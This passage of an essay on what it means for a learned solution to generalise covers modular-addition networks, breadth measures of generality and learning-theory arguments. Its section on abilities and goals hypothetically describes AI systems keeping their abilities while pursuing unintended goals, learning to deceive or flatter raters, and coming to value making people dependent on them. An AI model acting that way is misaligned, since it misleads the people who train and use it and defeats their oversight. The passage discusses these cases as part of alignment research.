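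Which algorithm appeared depended on the network's design. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of the attention mechanism and found a sharp switch from pizza to clock as it increased. In wider networks, the switch happened at a higher strength. They also found many networks that fitted neither description. By their strict criterion, only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that got every held-out sum right had arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. Some of the others had arranged the numbers in lines or three-dimensional curves, which they left to analyse later.

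Two later papers dispute that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one procedure, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets someone identify a number from 0 to 90 by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainder after division by 7 is 3, the number could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If the remainder after division by 13 is 10, it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to use in this way. McCracken and colleagues argue that a network instead uses each circle to pick out a group of numbers near the right answer, and that the groups from different circles overlap most strongly at the answer itself. They compare the clock and the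 pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined hundreds of trained networks, including the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the first layer of the published clock network, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation within the group of neurons they studied, and the points formed the same disc as in the pizza network. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. A network that received the two numbers side by side instead of combined formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut). But the disc is a flattened torus, so they count the two shapes as one family. Their evidence covers only modular addition.

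The number of algorithms depends on how finely researchers describe them. Zhong and colleagues measured differences between their networks, but two networks can differ in those ways and still follow the same procedure at a more abstract level.

Neither view of generality depends on who is right. A clock network and a pizza network that both get all 3,481 sums right represent the same hypothesis, so on the breadth view they are equally general. On the relative view, neither is a consistent alternative to the other, because a consistent alternative must give a different answer to at least one sum. A defender of the relative view could try to count different algorithms as alternatives, but if both algorithms are perfect, learning one instead of the other avoids no wrong answers and so doesn't make the network more general.

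The choice of algorithm matters once a network is imperfect. With only one circle left, the pizza network got every sum wrong when the two numbers differed by certain amounts, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The two damaged networks gave different answers, so they represented different hypotheses.

### Training on every input

If all 9,409 cells of the addition table are in the training data, only one function fits, even for a learner that can represent every table. The version space has one member, as it did for the straight-line learner, but here the data alone rule out every other function. The remaining function is correct as long as the training answers are.

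On the relative view, a learner trained on the whole table has nothing to generalise to. On the breadth view, its solution is completely general, and so is a list of the 9,409 answers. If a network trained on half the table and another trained on all of it end up with identical weights, only the first has generalised on the relative view, although nobody could tell the two apart by examining them.

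The graded version of the relative view makes the change less abrupt. A learner that considers every table possible has about 49,700 bits of uncertainty left after seeing 1,882 cells. This falls to 6.6 bits when one cell is hidden and to zero when none are. The last hidden cell is still a test, since a random guess has only a 1 in 97 chance of being right.

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, debated what full coverage achieves in the comments on a 2020 forum post, *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*. Outer alignment concerns whether the training objective matches what the designers want, and inner alignment concerns whether the trained system pursues that objective. Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the distinction, called an objective outer aligned if every model that is optimal under it, with perfect optimisation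 and unlimited data, behaves as intended. By unlimited data he meant that every input, including those the system will meet after training, has already appeared.

A critic objected that even with unlimited data, how often each input appears is still undetermined. A learner that minimises its average error will make mistakes on rare inputs if that lets it do better on common ones, so the best rule for one mixture of inputs may be poor for another. The defence was that in supervised learning, where every example has a label, a learner with a perfect score must get every example right, however rare.

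The critic replied that this works only if identical inputs always have identical labels. With enough brain or body scans, for instance, the same image would come from one patient with cancer and another without it, because a scan does not contain all the relevant information. Suppose that 60% of the patients with a certain image have cancer in the training data, but only 30% do at the hospital that later uses the system. The best rule for the training data is to answer "cancer", which is wrong for 40% of those patients in training and 70% at the hospital. More data of the same kind would not help. The critic added that the same problem arises when a learner treats two different images alike.

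The critic said that a model leaves out everything that makes generalisation error a problem in practice if it assumes that the correct label is always a fixed function of the input and that the learner can represent that function. Hubinger accepted this because he wanted a definition of outer alignment that excluded generalisation. The critic replied that a useful definition should distinguish generalisation problems from other problems, and should also apply where generalisation problems arise.

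Out of context, the critic's remark would be false. The addition table has a fixed target that the networks can represent, yet networks trained on too few cells still fail on the hidden ones. Both sides of the exchange assumed that every input had appeared, which leaves no unseen cases. The target must also be fixed, so that one answer per input is enough, and the learner must be able to represent the target to fit it perfectly. Every problem of generalisation that the relative view concerns can therefore still arise when there is a unique target that the learner can reach.

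### Abilities and goals

Feedback may also rule out all but one option in one respect while leaving many open in another. Some alignment researchers expect an AI system's abilities to generalise further than its goals, so that it stays competent in new situations but stops pursuing what its designers intended. Soares calls the generalisation of abilities the "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem*.

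One argument for this expectation, from a 2022 debate, is that there is essentially only one way to be highly capable, but a capable system could have almost any goal. The world consistently corrects false beliefs and bad predictions, whatever a system is trying to do. Only the training signal corrects its goals, and many goals may earn the same reward in training.

Suppose every exit door in the training mazes is red. A system that heads for exits and one that heads for red things will behave identically in those mazes, and both will learn to navigate well. In a new maze with a blue exit and a red wall, both will still avoid dead ends, but only the first will leave. The training data fitted both goals, even though most people would think only of the exit.

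Supporters of this argument say that abilities generalise because there is only one way to be capable, but on the strong version of the relative view, a system with only one way to be capable would not have generalised its abilities at all. So when they say that abilities "generalise further", they must mean something closer to breadth, in the sense that the system remains competent in more situations.

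The argument also depends heavily on the word "essentially". Zhong and colleagues and their critics disagreed about how many ways there are to add modulo 59, and it is much harder to say what would make two highly capable systems the same. The claim is more plausible if it means that capable systems will give similar answers to factual and practical questions, however they arrive at them.

Critics of the argument raised several other objections in 2022:

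- Human feedback also corrects a system, because developers train on data about people's preferences, and this pressure could be as strong as the pressure to predict well. Supporters answered that such training rewards whatever raters approve of, including successful deception.
- A system may need only to point its existing knowledge at the right target. Training GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, but adapting it to summarise text cost thousands.
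- Perfect planning takes too much computation, and the systems that people can actually build may not divide neatly into an ability and a separate goal. If so, there is no single setting for the goal that training leaves free.

The two sides also disagreed about what human evolution shows. Supporters pointed out that natural selection favoured reproduction and produced people intelligent enough to reach the moon, yet people use contraception. A critic replied that evolution could select only for more immediate things, such as eating well, gaining status, having sex and raising children, and that most people still pursue these. The experimental evidence consisted of demonstrations that a system can learn the wrong goal, and even supporters rated it as weak.

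A 2026 restatement depends less on the claim that there is only one way to be capable. In this version, general abilities help with almost any training task, so even a badly designed task will tend to teach them. A capable system can also keep correcting its abilities after training. For example, a system might learn the false belief that answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with 2. When it later uses a logarithm to model a bridge in a storm, the model will give bad results, and the system can trace the error. Training may therefore not need to rule out many of the flawed versions of an ability, as long as later experience can expose their flaws.

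Nothing comparable exposes a flaw in a goal. A system that has come to value making people dependent on it may notice this about itself, but whether it sees this as a fault depends on its other values.

The restatement adds a difficulty unrelated to having too many rules that fit the data. Raters may slightly prefer flattery to honesty without realising it. The system the designers intended would then score worse in training than one that flatters. The intended goal would therefore not be among those that best fit the data, and more data from the same raters would count further against it.

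## Why might only the breadth of a solution matter?

On the breadth view, how general a solution is depends only on how much of a *reference domain* (a set of weighted cases) it gets right.

As a formula, the breadth of a solution h is

B(h) = Σ w(x) · c(x), summed over every case x in the domain

where w(x) is the weight of the case, and c(x) is 1 if h gives the right output for x and 0 otherwise. The weights add up to 1. If each weight is the probability that a source D supplies the case, B(h) is simply 1 − L_D(h), or one minus the true error.

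Adding two digits from 0 to 9 is a task with 100 cases. Three possible solutions are a partial lookup table of the 25 sums in which both digits are below 5, a complete table of all 100 sums, and a short rule that counts up from the first digit by as many steps as the second. Any case missing from a table counts as wrong.

| Solution | Digits, equal weights | Digits, 90% of the weight on the 25 small sums | Numbers from 0 to 99, equal weights |
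|---|---|---|---|
| Partial table | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.0025 |
| Complete table of digits | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Short rule | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula contains no term for training data, a hypothesis class or a rival rule, so anyone who knows the right answers and the weights can work out a solution's breadth without knowing where the solution came from.

*Universal Intelligence* (2007) uses a much more ambitious sum of this kind to measure intelligence, which it describes informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The score of an agent π is

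Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

summed over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect there. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so an environment that needs 10 more bits than another counts about a thousandth as much. The definition places no limits on how the agent works inside. An agent that merely keeps a table of which rewards followed which actions outscores the chess computer Deep Blue, because it gains a little in almost every environment.

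### Why judge the solution alone?

The simplest argument for the breadth view is that users need correct outputs. Someone who adds up invoices with a calculator wants the right total and doesn't care whether the manufacturer considered other circuits.

Some definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's, take a similar approach. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework separates performance (depth) from generality (breadth). *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that the framework focuses on what a system can do, not on the processes behind it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades generality in five levels. The third requires success in task domains that call for different abilities, such as language and logic, and the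 fifth covers the entire range of human cognitive tasks.

However, the argument from users holds only if the reference domain includes everything the user will meet. Someone who has only added single digits has no reason to prefer the short rule to the complete table until they need to add a two-digit number. How a solution works can therefore matter to a user as a clue to its breadth on a wider domain.

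A second argument is that two systems that compute the same function should be equally general. Suppose two calculators give the same result for every input. Engineers picked the first from a million candidate designs, while the second was the only design anyone could have built. If a shop labelled the first "general" and the second "not general", customers would learn nothing from the labels about what the calculators do.

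A defender of the relative view can reply that some labels describe an object's history. A perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery because of how it was made. The argument therefore works only if "general" describes the object itself, as "waterproof" does, rather than its history. That seems right when we call a solution or a formula general, but not when we say that a learner *generalised*.

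The third argument is that we can't tell from a finished system what its learner might have done, but we can test how broadly the system works. Someone who finds a trained network with no documentation can't tell which cases it was trained on, and so can't tell which other rules would have fitted them. But if the network gets 3,000 randomly drawn cases right, they can be 95% confident that it is wrong on less than 0.1% of the domain by weight.

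This shows that breadth is easier to check, which is a good reason for testers to prefer it. The learner may still have had real alternatives, but finding them takes records of the training. Testers also can't judge breadth from the finished system alone, because they have to supply the right answers and the weights.

### Giving an answer and giving the right one

Some measures of generality count the cases in which a solution gives any answer at all. *GEAR*, the framework that ranks hypotheses by how many unseen cases they make predictions for, does this with a fixed set S of inputs. The generality of a hypothesis f is

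G(f) = (number of inputs in S for which f makes a prediction) / (number of inputs in S)

In the paper's example, S contains 0, 1 and 2. One hypothesis sends them to 1, 2 and 3, and another sends them to 1, 2 and 2. Both make a prediction for every input, so G is 1 for both. But if the target is "add 1" and breadth means the fraction of inputs predicted correctly, the first has a breadth of 1 and the second 2/3. The gap is much larger for the network that outputs 0 for every cell of the addition table modulo 97, which would have the highest possible G but is right in only about 1% of the cells.

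*GEAR* deliberately leaves out correctness on unseen inputs because it evaluates how well language models invent explanations for a few observations, and several explanations may be reasonable. The researchers re-examined four existing benchmarks and found that scoring against a single approved answer marked about 80% of equally plausible hypotheses as wrong. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, they also value breadth of prediction because a hypothesis that makes predictions about more cases can fail in more ways, so we can trust it more if it survives testing.

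The framework also has a separate score for rival hypotheses, which it calls diversity. One version counts the distinct predictions per input across a set of hypotheses. The two hypotheses above make four distinct predictions on three inputs, so they score 4/3. Adding a third hypothesis could change this score, but not the G of the first two. *GEAR* thus treats having rivals as a property of the set, and generality as a property of each hypothesis by itself.

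Logicians can compare how general two expressions are without counting. *Anti-unification and Generalization* (Cerna and Kutsia, 2023) surveys methods for finding what symbolic expressions have in common. In the basic case, one expression is more general than a second if replacing variables in the first can turn it into the second. For example, x + y is more general than x + x, because replacing y with x gives x + x. Both are generalisations of 3 + 3 and 5 + 5, but x + x is the *least general* one because it keeps everything the two sums share.

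This ordering leaves many pairs unranked. Neither x + x nor 3 + y is an instance of the other, so neither is more general. The ordering also does not depend on truth. The equation x − y = y − x is as general in form as x + y = y + x, though the first is false for most numbers.

The least general generalisation of two expressions depends on which expressions count as equal. For 2 + 2 + 5 and 5 + 5 + 2, with the additions done from left to right, it is x + x + y if the order of the terms matters. If people may rearrange and regroup the terms, x + 2 + 5 also covers both sums, and neither x + x + y nor x + 2 + 5 is an instance of the other. Cerna and Kutsia give the same example in abstract symbols.

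### Where the failures fall

A single figure for breadth can also hide important differences between systems that get the same number of cases right. A measure proposed in 2021 separates *capability*, which is how far up a scale of difficulty an agent gets, from *generality*, which is how consistently it succeeds on everything up to that level. If Ψ is the area under the curve of success against difficulty, and H is the average difficulty at which the agent succeeds, then

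spread = √(Ψ(2H − Ψ))

and generality is 1 divided by the spread. An agent that can do everything up to some level and nothing beyond it has a spread of zero, so its generality is infinite. A normalised version runs from −1 to +1 instead.

The agents below are hypothetical. They face tasks spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10.

| What the agent can do | Breadth, equal weights | Capability | Spread | Normalised generality |
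|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 5, nothing harder | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | +1 |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Only tasks harder than 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 7.1 | −1 |

One test of the measure compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on puzzles that involve continuing a series of letters. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions did very well on capability but had lower generality than most of the people, because they solved some hard series of the kind they were built for and missed simple series of other kinds. People can have such gaps too. In a maze test with 496 participants, about 13% had a normalised generality below zero, meaning they tended to fail on the easier mazes.

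This measure is similar to the breadth view, since it is based on an agent's results and not on how the agent acquired its skills. But an agent that can do only trivial tasks can count as perfectly general, as long as it can do all of them. That makes sense for comparing animals or AI systems that face tasks of varying difficulty. The measure is less useful for the addition table, where no cell is obviously harder than another.

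### Is a complete lookup table fully general?

The complete table of digit sums is as general as the short rule by the formula. Many people will find this hard to accept, because the table seems to contain a hundred separate facts and no general idea.

The forum post *Artificial Addition* makes fun of a related attitude. It imagines a world in which experts enter arithmetical facts into pocket calculators by hand, for starting values from zero to one hundred, which would take 10,201 entries for addition alone. Philosophers in this world argue that the calculators only simulate addition. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) makes a serious version of the complaint about definitions of AGI that list tasks. A very large collection of narrow abilities could nearly meet such a definition without having what the definition was meant to capture. The paper adds that these definitions "count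 outputs without counting costs".

A defender of the breadth view can agree that the table is a very inefficient way to be right, since it needs one entry for every case, and still call it general. Its inefficiency is separate from its breadth, just as a car's fuel consumption is separate from its top speed.

A stronger reply is that complete tables soon become impossible. Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, imagines someone in a room who can't add. People pass in lists of twenty 10-digit numbers and expect the total. The person could look it up in a book with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. Levesque was responding to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone follows a rule book and answers messages in Chinese without understanding them. He agrees that the person with the huge book would produce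 correct sums without adding, but points out that no such book can exist. It would need 10^200 entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100. (The usual estimate is nearer 10^80, which makes things worse for the book.)

Levesque considers a partial table with 10^20 entries, roughly the limit of what people could build when he was writing. If all lists have equal weight, its breadth is only 10^20 / 10^200, or 10^(−180). Another book gives the correct sum for every list and is no longer than a pamphlet. Its first procedure is a 10-by-10 table of digit sums. The other three use that table to add a digit to a running total, then a column of digits, and then all ten columns from right to left, carrying as they go. Levesque argues that someone who memorises this book really does learn to add.

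Even the pamphlet contains a lookup table, but its procedures use the same hundred entries for 600 lookups per list, so a few stored facts cover an enormous number of cases. On a domain of this size, great breadth is strong evidence that a system has something better than a list of answers. Anyone who values rules over tables can therefore often use breadth to tell them apart.

This reply fails for small domains. All 9,409 sums modulo 97 fit in a small file, and anyone who holds the breadth view has to accept that the file is fully general over that domain. They can add that most people are uneasy about this because they imagine a wider domain. The file would be useless for sums modulo 98, but so would a rule with the number 97 fixed in it. A rule that took the modulus as a third input would cover more of the wider domain than either, so it would be more general on the breadth view.

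### General over what?

That reply relies on changing the domain. But if changing the domain can change whether a solution counts as general, generality is relative on the breadth view too.

*GEAR* acknowledges this and gives an example in which the ranking depends on the domain. Dividing a number by itself counts as more general than reversing its digits in arithmetic, but reversal counts as more general in programming because it also works on text, lists and other sequences. The framework therefore compares hypotheses only on a set of inputs fixed in advance.

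Definitions of AGI also depend on a choice of domain. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the cognitive abilities that well-educated people often have, leaving out physical skills and specialised knowledge that is mainly of economic value. Someone who cared about which jobs a system could do would choose a different domain, and could disagree about how general the system is while agreeing on which of its answers are correct. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) objects to using people as the standard at all, on the grounds that humans are not general intelligences. It quotes a definition of generality based on human cognition that includes the caveat that it is "only 'general' in a limited sense".

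The 2021 measure depends on a scale of difficulty in much the same way. The paper that proposed it compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species. When difficulty meant that a flower's nearest neighbours in the data belonged to other species, the most general program was a kind of decision tree. When difficulty meant the number of conditions a decision tree needed to classify the flower, the most general was a different type of program, a support vector machine.

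So the breadth view does make generality relative, but to the choice of cases and their weights. Once these are fixed, a solution's breadth doesn't depend on what else the learner might have done, as its generality would on the relative view. Similarly, a mountain's height depends on the level from which people measure it, but not on whether there are other mountains.

Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. If one solution is right wherever another is right, and in some further cases too, no choice of weights can make it less general. Lehtinen (2021), in *The epistemic benefits of generalisation in modelling I*, relies on a similar idea. Scientific models often apply to infinitely many possible systems, so we can't compare the models by counting those systems. But if all the systems that fit one model's description also fit another's, and not the other way round, the second model is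 more general. The ordering in logic works this way too. The weights matter when each solution is right somewhere that the other is wrong, as with two partial tables that list different sums.

Rival hypotheses can still influence the choice of weights. *Universal Intelligence* gives simple environments more weight because many hypotheses fit any set of observations, and the relative view starts from the same fact. With these weights, agents that prefer the simpler hypothesis score higher on average. In that sense, the measure depends on a view about which alternatives an agent should pass over.

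But the score does not depend on whether the agent had those alternatives. An agent that could never have thought of a more complicated hypothesis gets the same score as one that considered and rejected it, provided they act the same way.

### What do we learn when a result applies more widely?

Covering more cases makes a claim more useful, but not necessarily more likely to be true. Lehtinen distinguishes three ways scientists make a model more general: they apply it to a new kind of system, make it more abstract so that it describes more systems in less detail, or show that a result still holds without one of the assumptions used to derive it. He argues that only the last is in itself a reason for more confidence in the result.

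His examples come from economics, where researchers often adopt assumptions they know to be false because the mathematics would otherwise be too hard. In 1980, Paul Krugman derived the result that countries export the goods for which they have a large home market. He first assumed two countries with equal populations, then showed that the result holds for populations of any size, so it did not depend on the false assumption. Similarly, in 1935 Abraham Wald proved that prices exist at which all markets balance, but he assumed that demand for each good depends only on its own price, which rules out substitutes such as tea and coffee. A year later he allowed demand to depend on every price, and the result still held.

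Some results no longer hold when a model is made more general. In Avinash Dixit and Joseph Stiglitz's model, markets with many similar products offer the ideal number of varieties. When two later economists replaced its assumption about consumers' preferences with a more general one, they found there could be too many varieties or too few. The model still described such markets, but its original result no longer applied to all of them.

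Krugman's success is informative because such an attempt can fail. The relative view also ties credit to the possibility of going wrong. Here, however, the possibility is that the result depends on an assumption, which affects how confident people should be in the result. It doesn't require that Krugman might have adopted a different result, and it doesn't change how many cases his result covers.

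The breadth view may also help explain why a complete lookup table seems inferior to a rule. Adding a correct entry to a table increases its breadth but gives little reason to trust the other entries, apart from what it suggests about how careful their compiler was. When a rule that people devised for small numbers also works for large ones, they learn that its success did not depend on the numbers being small. On the breadth view, the table and the rule can still be equally general, but they differ in how much evidence one correct answer provides about the next.

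## Which alternatives count?

Unlike the breadth view, the relative view requires knowing what else a learner might have done. But "could have settled on another rule" can mean at least four different things, which differ most clearly for a learner that makes no random choices.

### Four readings of "could have chosen"

The cubic learner modulo 19 described earlier always adopts the lowest-degree polynomial that fits its observations. From its observations at 4, 8 and 11, it adopts x every time the experiment is repeated. In what sense could it have adopted another rule?

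1. Another rule in its hypothesis class fits the data. There are 18 other cubics that do.
2. Another random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) or another order of the data would have led it to a different rule. This learner has no seed and ignores the order, so it has no alternatives of this kind.
3. Another reasonable learner would have produced a different rule. A nearest-neighbour learner, for example, copies the output of the closest input it has seen on the ordinary number line. From the same three observations, it would send 0 to 4.
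4. The learner would have found a different rule if the target had been different. If the target had been x + 1, the three outputs would have been 5, 9 and 12, and the learner would have adopted x + 1.

The table adds two simpler learners that also end up with plain x. One can represent only straight lines, and the other outputs x regardless of the data.

| Reading | Lowest-degree learner | Straight-line learner | Learner that always answers x |
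|---|---|---|---|
| Another rule in its class fits | Yes, 18 cubics | No | No |
| Another seed or data order | No | No | No |
| Another reasonable learner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A different target | Yes, 6,859 possible rules | Yes, 361 possible rules | No |

The lowest-degree learner can arrive at 6,859 different polynomials, one for each way of assigning outputs to the inputs 4, 8 and 11.

One possible objection is that a deterministic learner, given its design and data, could not have reached any other solution. The same is true of a neural network once its seed, data order and hardware details are fixed, so if the objection succeeds, no learner generalises on the relative view.

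Defenders of the first reading have no good answer to this. The 18 other cubics are in the class, but the learner will never adopt any of them on these data. Defenders can reply that the learner would adopt one of them if a fourth observation required it. That is true, but it concerns what the learner would do with different data, which is the fourth reading.

On the second reading, the objection succeeds for any learner without randomness. The reading also gives odd results for learners that use a random seed. Suppose a network finds the correct addition table with 99 seeds out of 100. It counts as generalising because it had an alternative. If its designers then improve it until it succeeds with every seed, it has no alternative and no longer counts as generalising. Yet the relative view needs reliable success to tell generalising from luck, so perfect reliability should not count against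 a learner.

The third reading avoids the objection, but only because it is about other learners. What another learner would have done doesn't show what this one could have done, just as one driver's willingness to turn left at a junction doesn't show that another driver could have. The third reading also leads to the same result for all three learners in the table, including the one that ignores its data.

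The fourth reading survives for a better reason. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, treats a learning method formally as a function from all possible samples to hypotheses. A function can be perfectly deterministic and still give different outputs for different inputs. If A is the learner and S_f is the sample it would receive when the target is f, the fourth reading requires that

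A(S_g) ≠ A(S_f) for some other target g

This is a fact about how the learner works, and anyone who can rerun it on new data can check it.

However, if the target had been x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), the three observations would have been the same, and the learner would still have adopted x. A deterministic learner can respond to a change of target only if the change alters its training data. The other rules it might have adopted therefore conflict with the data it actually had, so they are not consistent alternatives. A defender who appeals to these rules has to give up the strong version of the relative view and keep only the weaker one, on which the learner needs alternatives at the outset.

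The condition is also too weak. A lookup table of the training cells meets it, since the table would have had different entries if the target had been different. To exclude the table, the defender has to add that the learner would have been right about *unseen* inputs for a range of targets. This leaves open which targets the range should include.

### What if every possible function counts?

The broadest option is to count every logically possible function. No learner then does better than any other, because at any unseen input the functions that fit the data split evenly among the possible answers.

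Cullen Schaffer gave a version of this result in 1994 as a "conservation law for generalization performance". Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, quote him as concluding that, for any learning algorithm and bias, "generalization is a zero-sum enterprise", meaning that a learner loses as much on some targets as it gains on others.

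Two of the learners above illustrate the law. Suppose the target is either x or a step function that returns 10 for inputs of 10 or more and 0 for smaller inputs. The learners are again given the outputs for 4, 8 and 11, which leaves 16 inputs unseen.

| Target | Lowest-degree learner | Nearest-neighbour learner |
|---|---|---|
| Plain x | 16 of 16 right | 0 of 16 right |
| Step function | 0 of 16 right | 16 of 16 right |
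| Average over all functions | 0.84 of 16 right | 0.84 of 16 right |

For the step function, the lowest-degree learner chooses 5(x − 4)(x − 8), which gives the right output only at the three inputs the learner has seen. The average in the last row, one in 19, is what a learner would get by guessing.

If every function counts as a possible target, requiring a learner to be right for a range of targets doesn't distinguish any learner from a random guesser. The relative view would then imply that either every learner generalises or none does.

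Rao and colleagues accept that the law is true but deny that it matters much. The law adds up performance over all targets without regard to how likely each one is, and they argue that this is relevant only in a "uniformly random universe". They propose to measure expected performance instead, which takes those probabilities into account:

expected performance = Σ P(f) · (performance on f), summed over every target f

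If plain x came up 70% of the time and the step function 30%, the lowest-degree learner would get 11.2 of the 16 unseen inputs right on average and the nearest-neighbour learner 4.8. Both would do far better than guessing. Rao and colleagues argue that expected performance is conserved only if the universe has certain symmetries, and that we have no reason to assume in advance that it does.

This reply shows that learning can work, but not that any particular learner will. Having no reason to assume that all targets are equally likely doesn't give us a reason to assume that plain x is likelier than the step function. A learner's expected performance could be below chance if the probabilities favour the targets it handles badly. The relative view therefore still needs a way to decide which targets, or which rival rules, deserve attention.

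### Taking the class as given

One option is to let people specify the alternatives before learning starts. Sterkenburg defends a form of this for *empirical risk minimisation*, which chooses whichever rule in a class makes the fewest errors on the sample. He describes the method as needing both a sample and a hypothesis class each time it is used. The class expresses what people already believe about the problem.

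The error of the chosen rule ĥ then has two parts:

L_D(ĥ) = min L_D(h) + [ L_D(ĥ) − min L_D(h) ]

where each minimum is over the rules h in the class. The first part, the approximation error, is the error of the best rule in the class. The second, the estimation error, is how much worse the chosen rule is than the best one.

Suppose the class is the straight lines modulo 19, the target is the step function and every input is equally likely. The best line is "always 0", which is wrong at 9 of the 19 inputs, so the approximation error is about 47%. No line fits all three observations, but three lines each fit two of them. If the learner picks "always 0", its estimation error is zero. If it picks either of the others, it is wrong at 17 inputs, 8 more than the best line, so its estimation error is 8/19, or about 42%.

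More data can reduce the estimation error but not the approximation error. For yes-or-no problems, Sterkenburg sets out the standard guarantee, in which a large enough sample brings the estimation error below any chosen ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever source the cases come from. Up to a constant, the number of cases required is

(d − log δ) / ε²

where d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. Consider rules of the form "yes from some number upwards". They can label any single number yes or no, but they can't label a smaller number yes and a larger one no, so d is 1. For the class of all yes-or-no rules on an infinite domain, d is infinite and no such guarantee exists.

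The VC dimension is a useful way to count alternatives because it depends only on how rules label inputs, not on how people write the rules down. Sterkenburg gives the example of the family of curves sin(αx), which has infinite VC dimension even though it has only one adjustable number, α. There are arbitrarily large sets of inputs that these curves can split in every possible way as α varies.

Sterkenburg calls the resulting justification *model-relative*. Empirical risk minimisation is a good method relative to any suitable class it is given, but the class itself has no absolute justification. The results that rule out a universal learner apply only to methods with a fixed class, which take only data as input. Any such method does badly in some situations where the same procedure with another class does well.

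He does not see this as a defeat. Someone who keeps asking what justifies the class, and then what justifies that answer, will end up a sceptic. Following philosophers such as Charles Peirce and Isaac Levi, he suggests that people always start with beliefs they don't actually doubt, and that the useful question is how to improve them.

A defender of the relative view could adopt this idea. The alternatives that count would be those in a class that reflects what people take seriously about the problem. Like the question of how good the method is, "did the learner generalise?" would have an answer only relative to that class.

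This works best when somebody has chosen a class for stated reasons. Sterkenburg concedes that much of deep learning proceeds by trial and error, with designs whose biases are poorly understood. The designers of a network trained on the addition table may have no list of the tables they took seriously, and may know only that the network could represent a great many tables.

### Where do the starting beliefs come from?

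In *The Relativity of Induction*, Muhlstein (2020) looks for an answer in earlier learning. He describes a learner as a probability distribution over all infinite data sequences that an algorithm could generate. After observing each item, the learner removes the sequences that conflict with it and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add to 1.

A *general* model in his sense gives every sequence a nonzero probability, while a *special* model, such as the straight-line learner, gives some sequences zero probability.

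Even for a general model, much depends on the starting probabilities, and Muhlstein argues that simplicity can't settle them. A common proposal is to give more probability to sequences with shorter descriptions. But description lengths depend on the language. In a language with a one-symbol name for the rule that counts the regions of a circle, the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31 has a shorter description than the doubling sequence. Muhlstein shows that, for any ordering of a finite set of hypotheses, some language ranks them in that order. This remains true of the hypotheses left after any finite amount of data.

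Muhlstein argues that whichever language people start with will look simplest, because describing anything in another language requires a translator. The translator between two languages has a fixed length, so the length of a description can differ between them by only a limited amount, and enough data will eventually outweigh the difference. But no fixed amount of data is enough for every language.

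He concludes that all learning is relative to an initial guess. A line y = Ax + b and a parabola y = x² + Ax + b are equally complex on the usual measures, as are the two classes of 361 rules modulo 19. He therefore leaves the choice between the line and the parabola to the researcher's beliefs about the world.

To explain where those beliefs come from, Muhlstein imagines a chain of learners, each of which starts with the final probabilities of the one before. The first starts with a random guess, but later ones inherit the results of a great deal of observation. Evolution, culture and science form chains of this kind, and he counts the researchers who design a network as part of the system that learns. On this account, an alternative counts in proportion to the probability that the learner's history still gives it.

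The chain explains why a learner might start with good beliefs, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner will. In Muhlstein's deterministic setting, new data can never lower the probability of the true sequence, since the learner only removes false ones. The learner's predictions can still get worse. Suppose it gives 10% to the true sequence, 80% to one that is wrong about the next item but right about everything after it, and 10% to one that is right about the next item and wrong from then on. After the next item, the true sequence has 50%, but the chance of a correct prediction about later items has dropped from 90% to 50%.

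Muhlstein claims only that people can reasonably suspect that a late member of the chain is well matched to the world. Even this modest claim depends on the assumption that the beliefs that succeeded in the past will also succeed in the future. Past success alone can't establish this, as Ebtekar and colleagues proved for series of learning problems.

### Rivals within reach

Ebtekar and colleagues try to restrict the rivals without assuming anything about the world. They too run into the problem of "could have chosen" when they consider an engineer building an AI system. If the engineer is also a physical system that follows an algorithm, what she will write is already determined. But if she could have written *any* program, she should have written one that already contains the answers to the test.

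Their middle way, which builds on work by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, is to count only *accessible* methods, meaning those that a short program can produce from the information someone already has. They call that information, together with the means of computing with it, a *vantage point*. The text of *Hamlet*, for instance, is long, but a person with an internet connection can get it with a short command. Next year's sports results are inaccessible to everyone, and so is a method that works only with one random seed that nobody knows.

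This greatly reduces the number of rivals in the modulo 19 case. It is easy to write a program that settles on plain x after the first observation. Ebtekar and colleagues say that no accessible program would settle specifically on x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) before seeing all three observations, because it would already have to contain equivalent information. Most of the other 288 quintillion functions that fit look random on the unseen inputs, and no short program would find them.

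The main theorem concerns predictors that receive a string of bits x one at a time and give a probability to each possible next bit. If ν(x) is the product of the probabilities that a predictor gave to the bits that actually occurred, its loss is

L(ν, x) = −log₂ ν(x)

A predictor that gives every bit a probability of one half loses one bit per prediction, or 1,000 bits over 1,000 coin flips. The theorem takes four steps.

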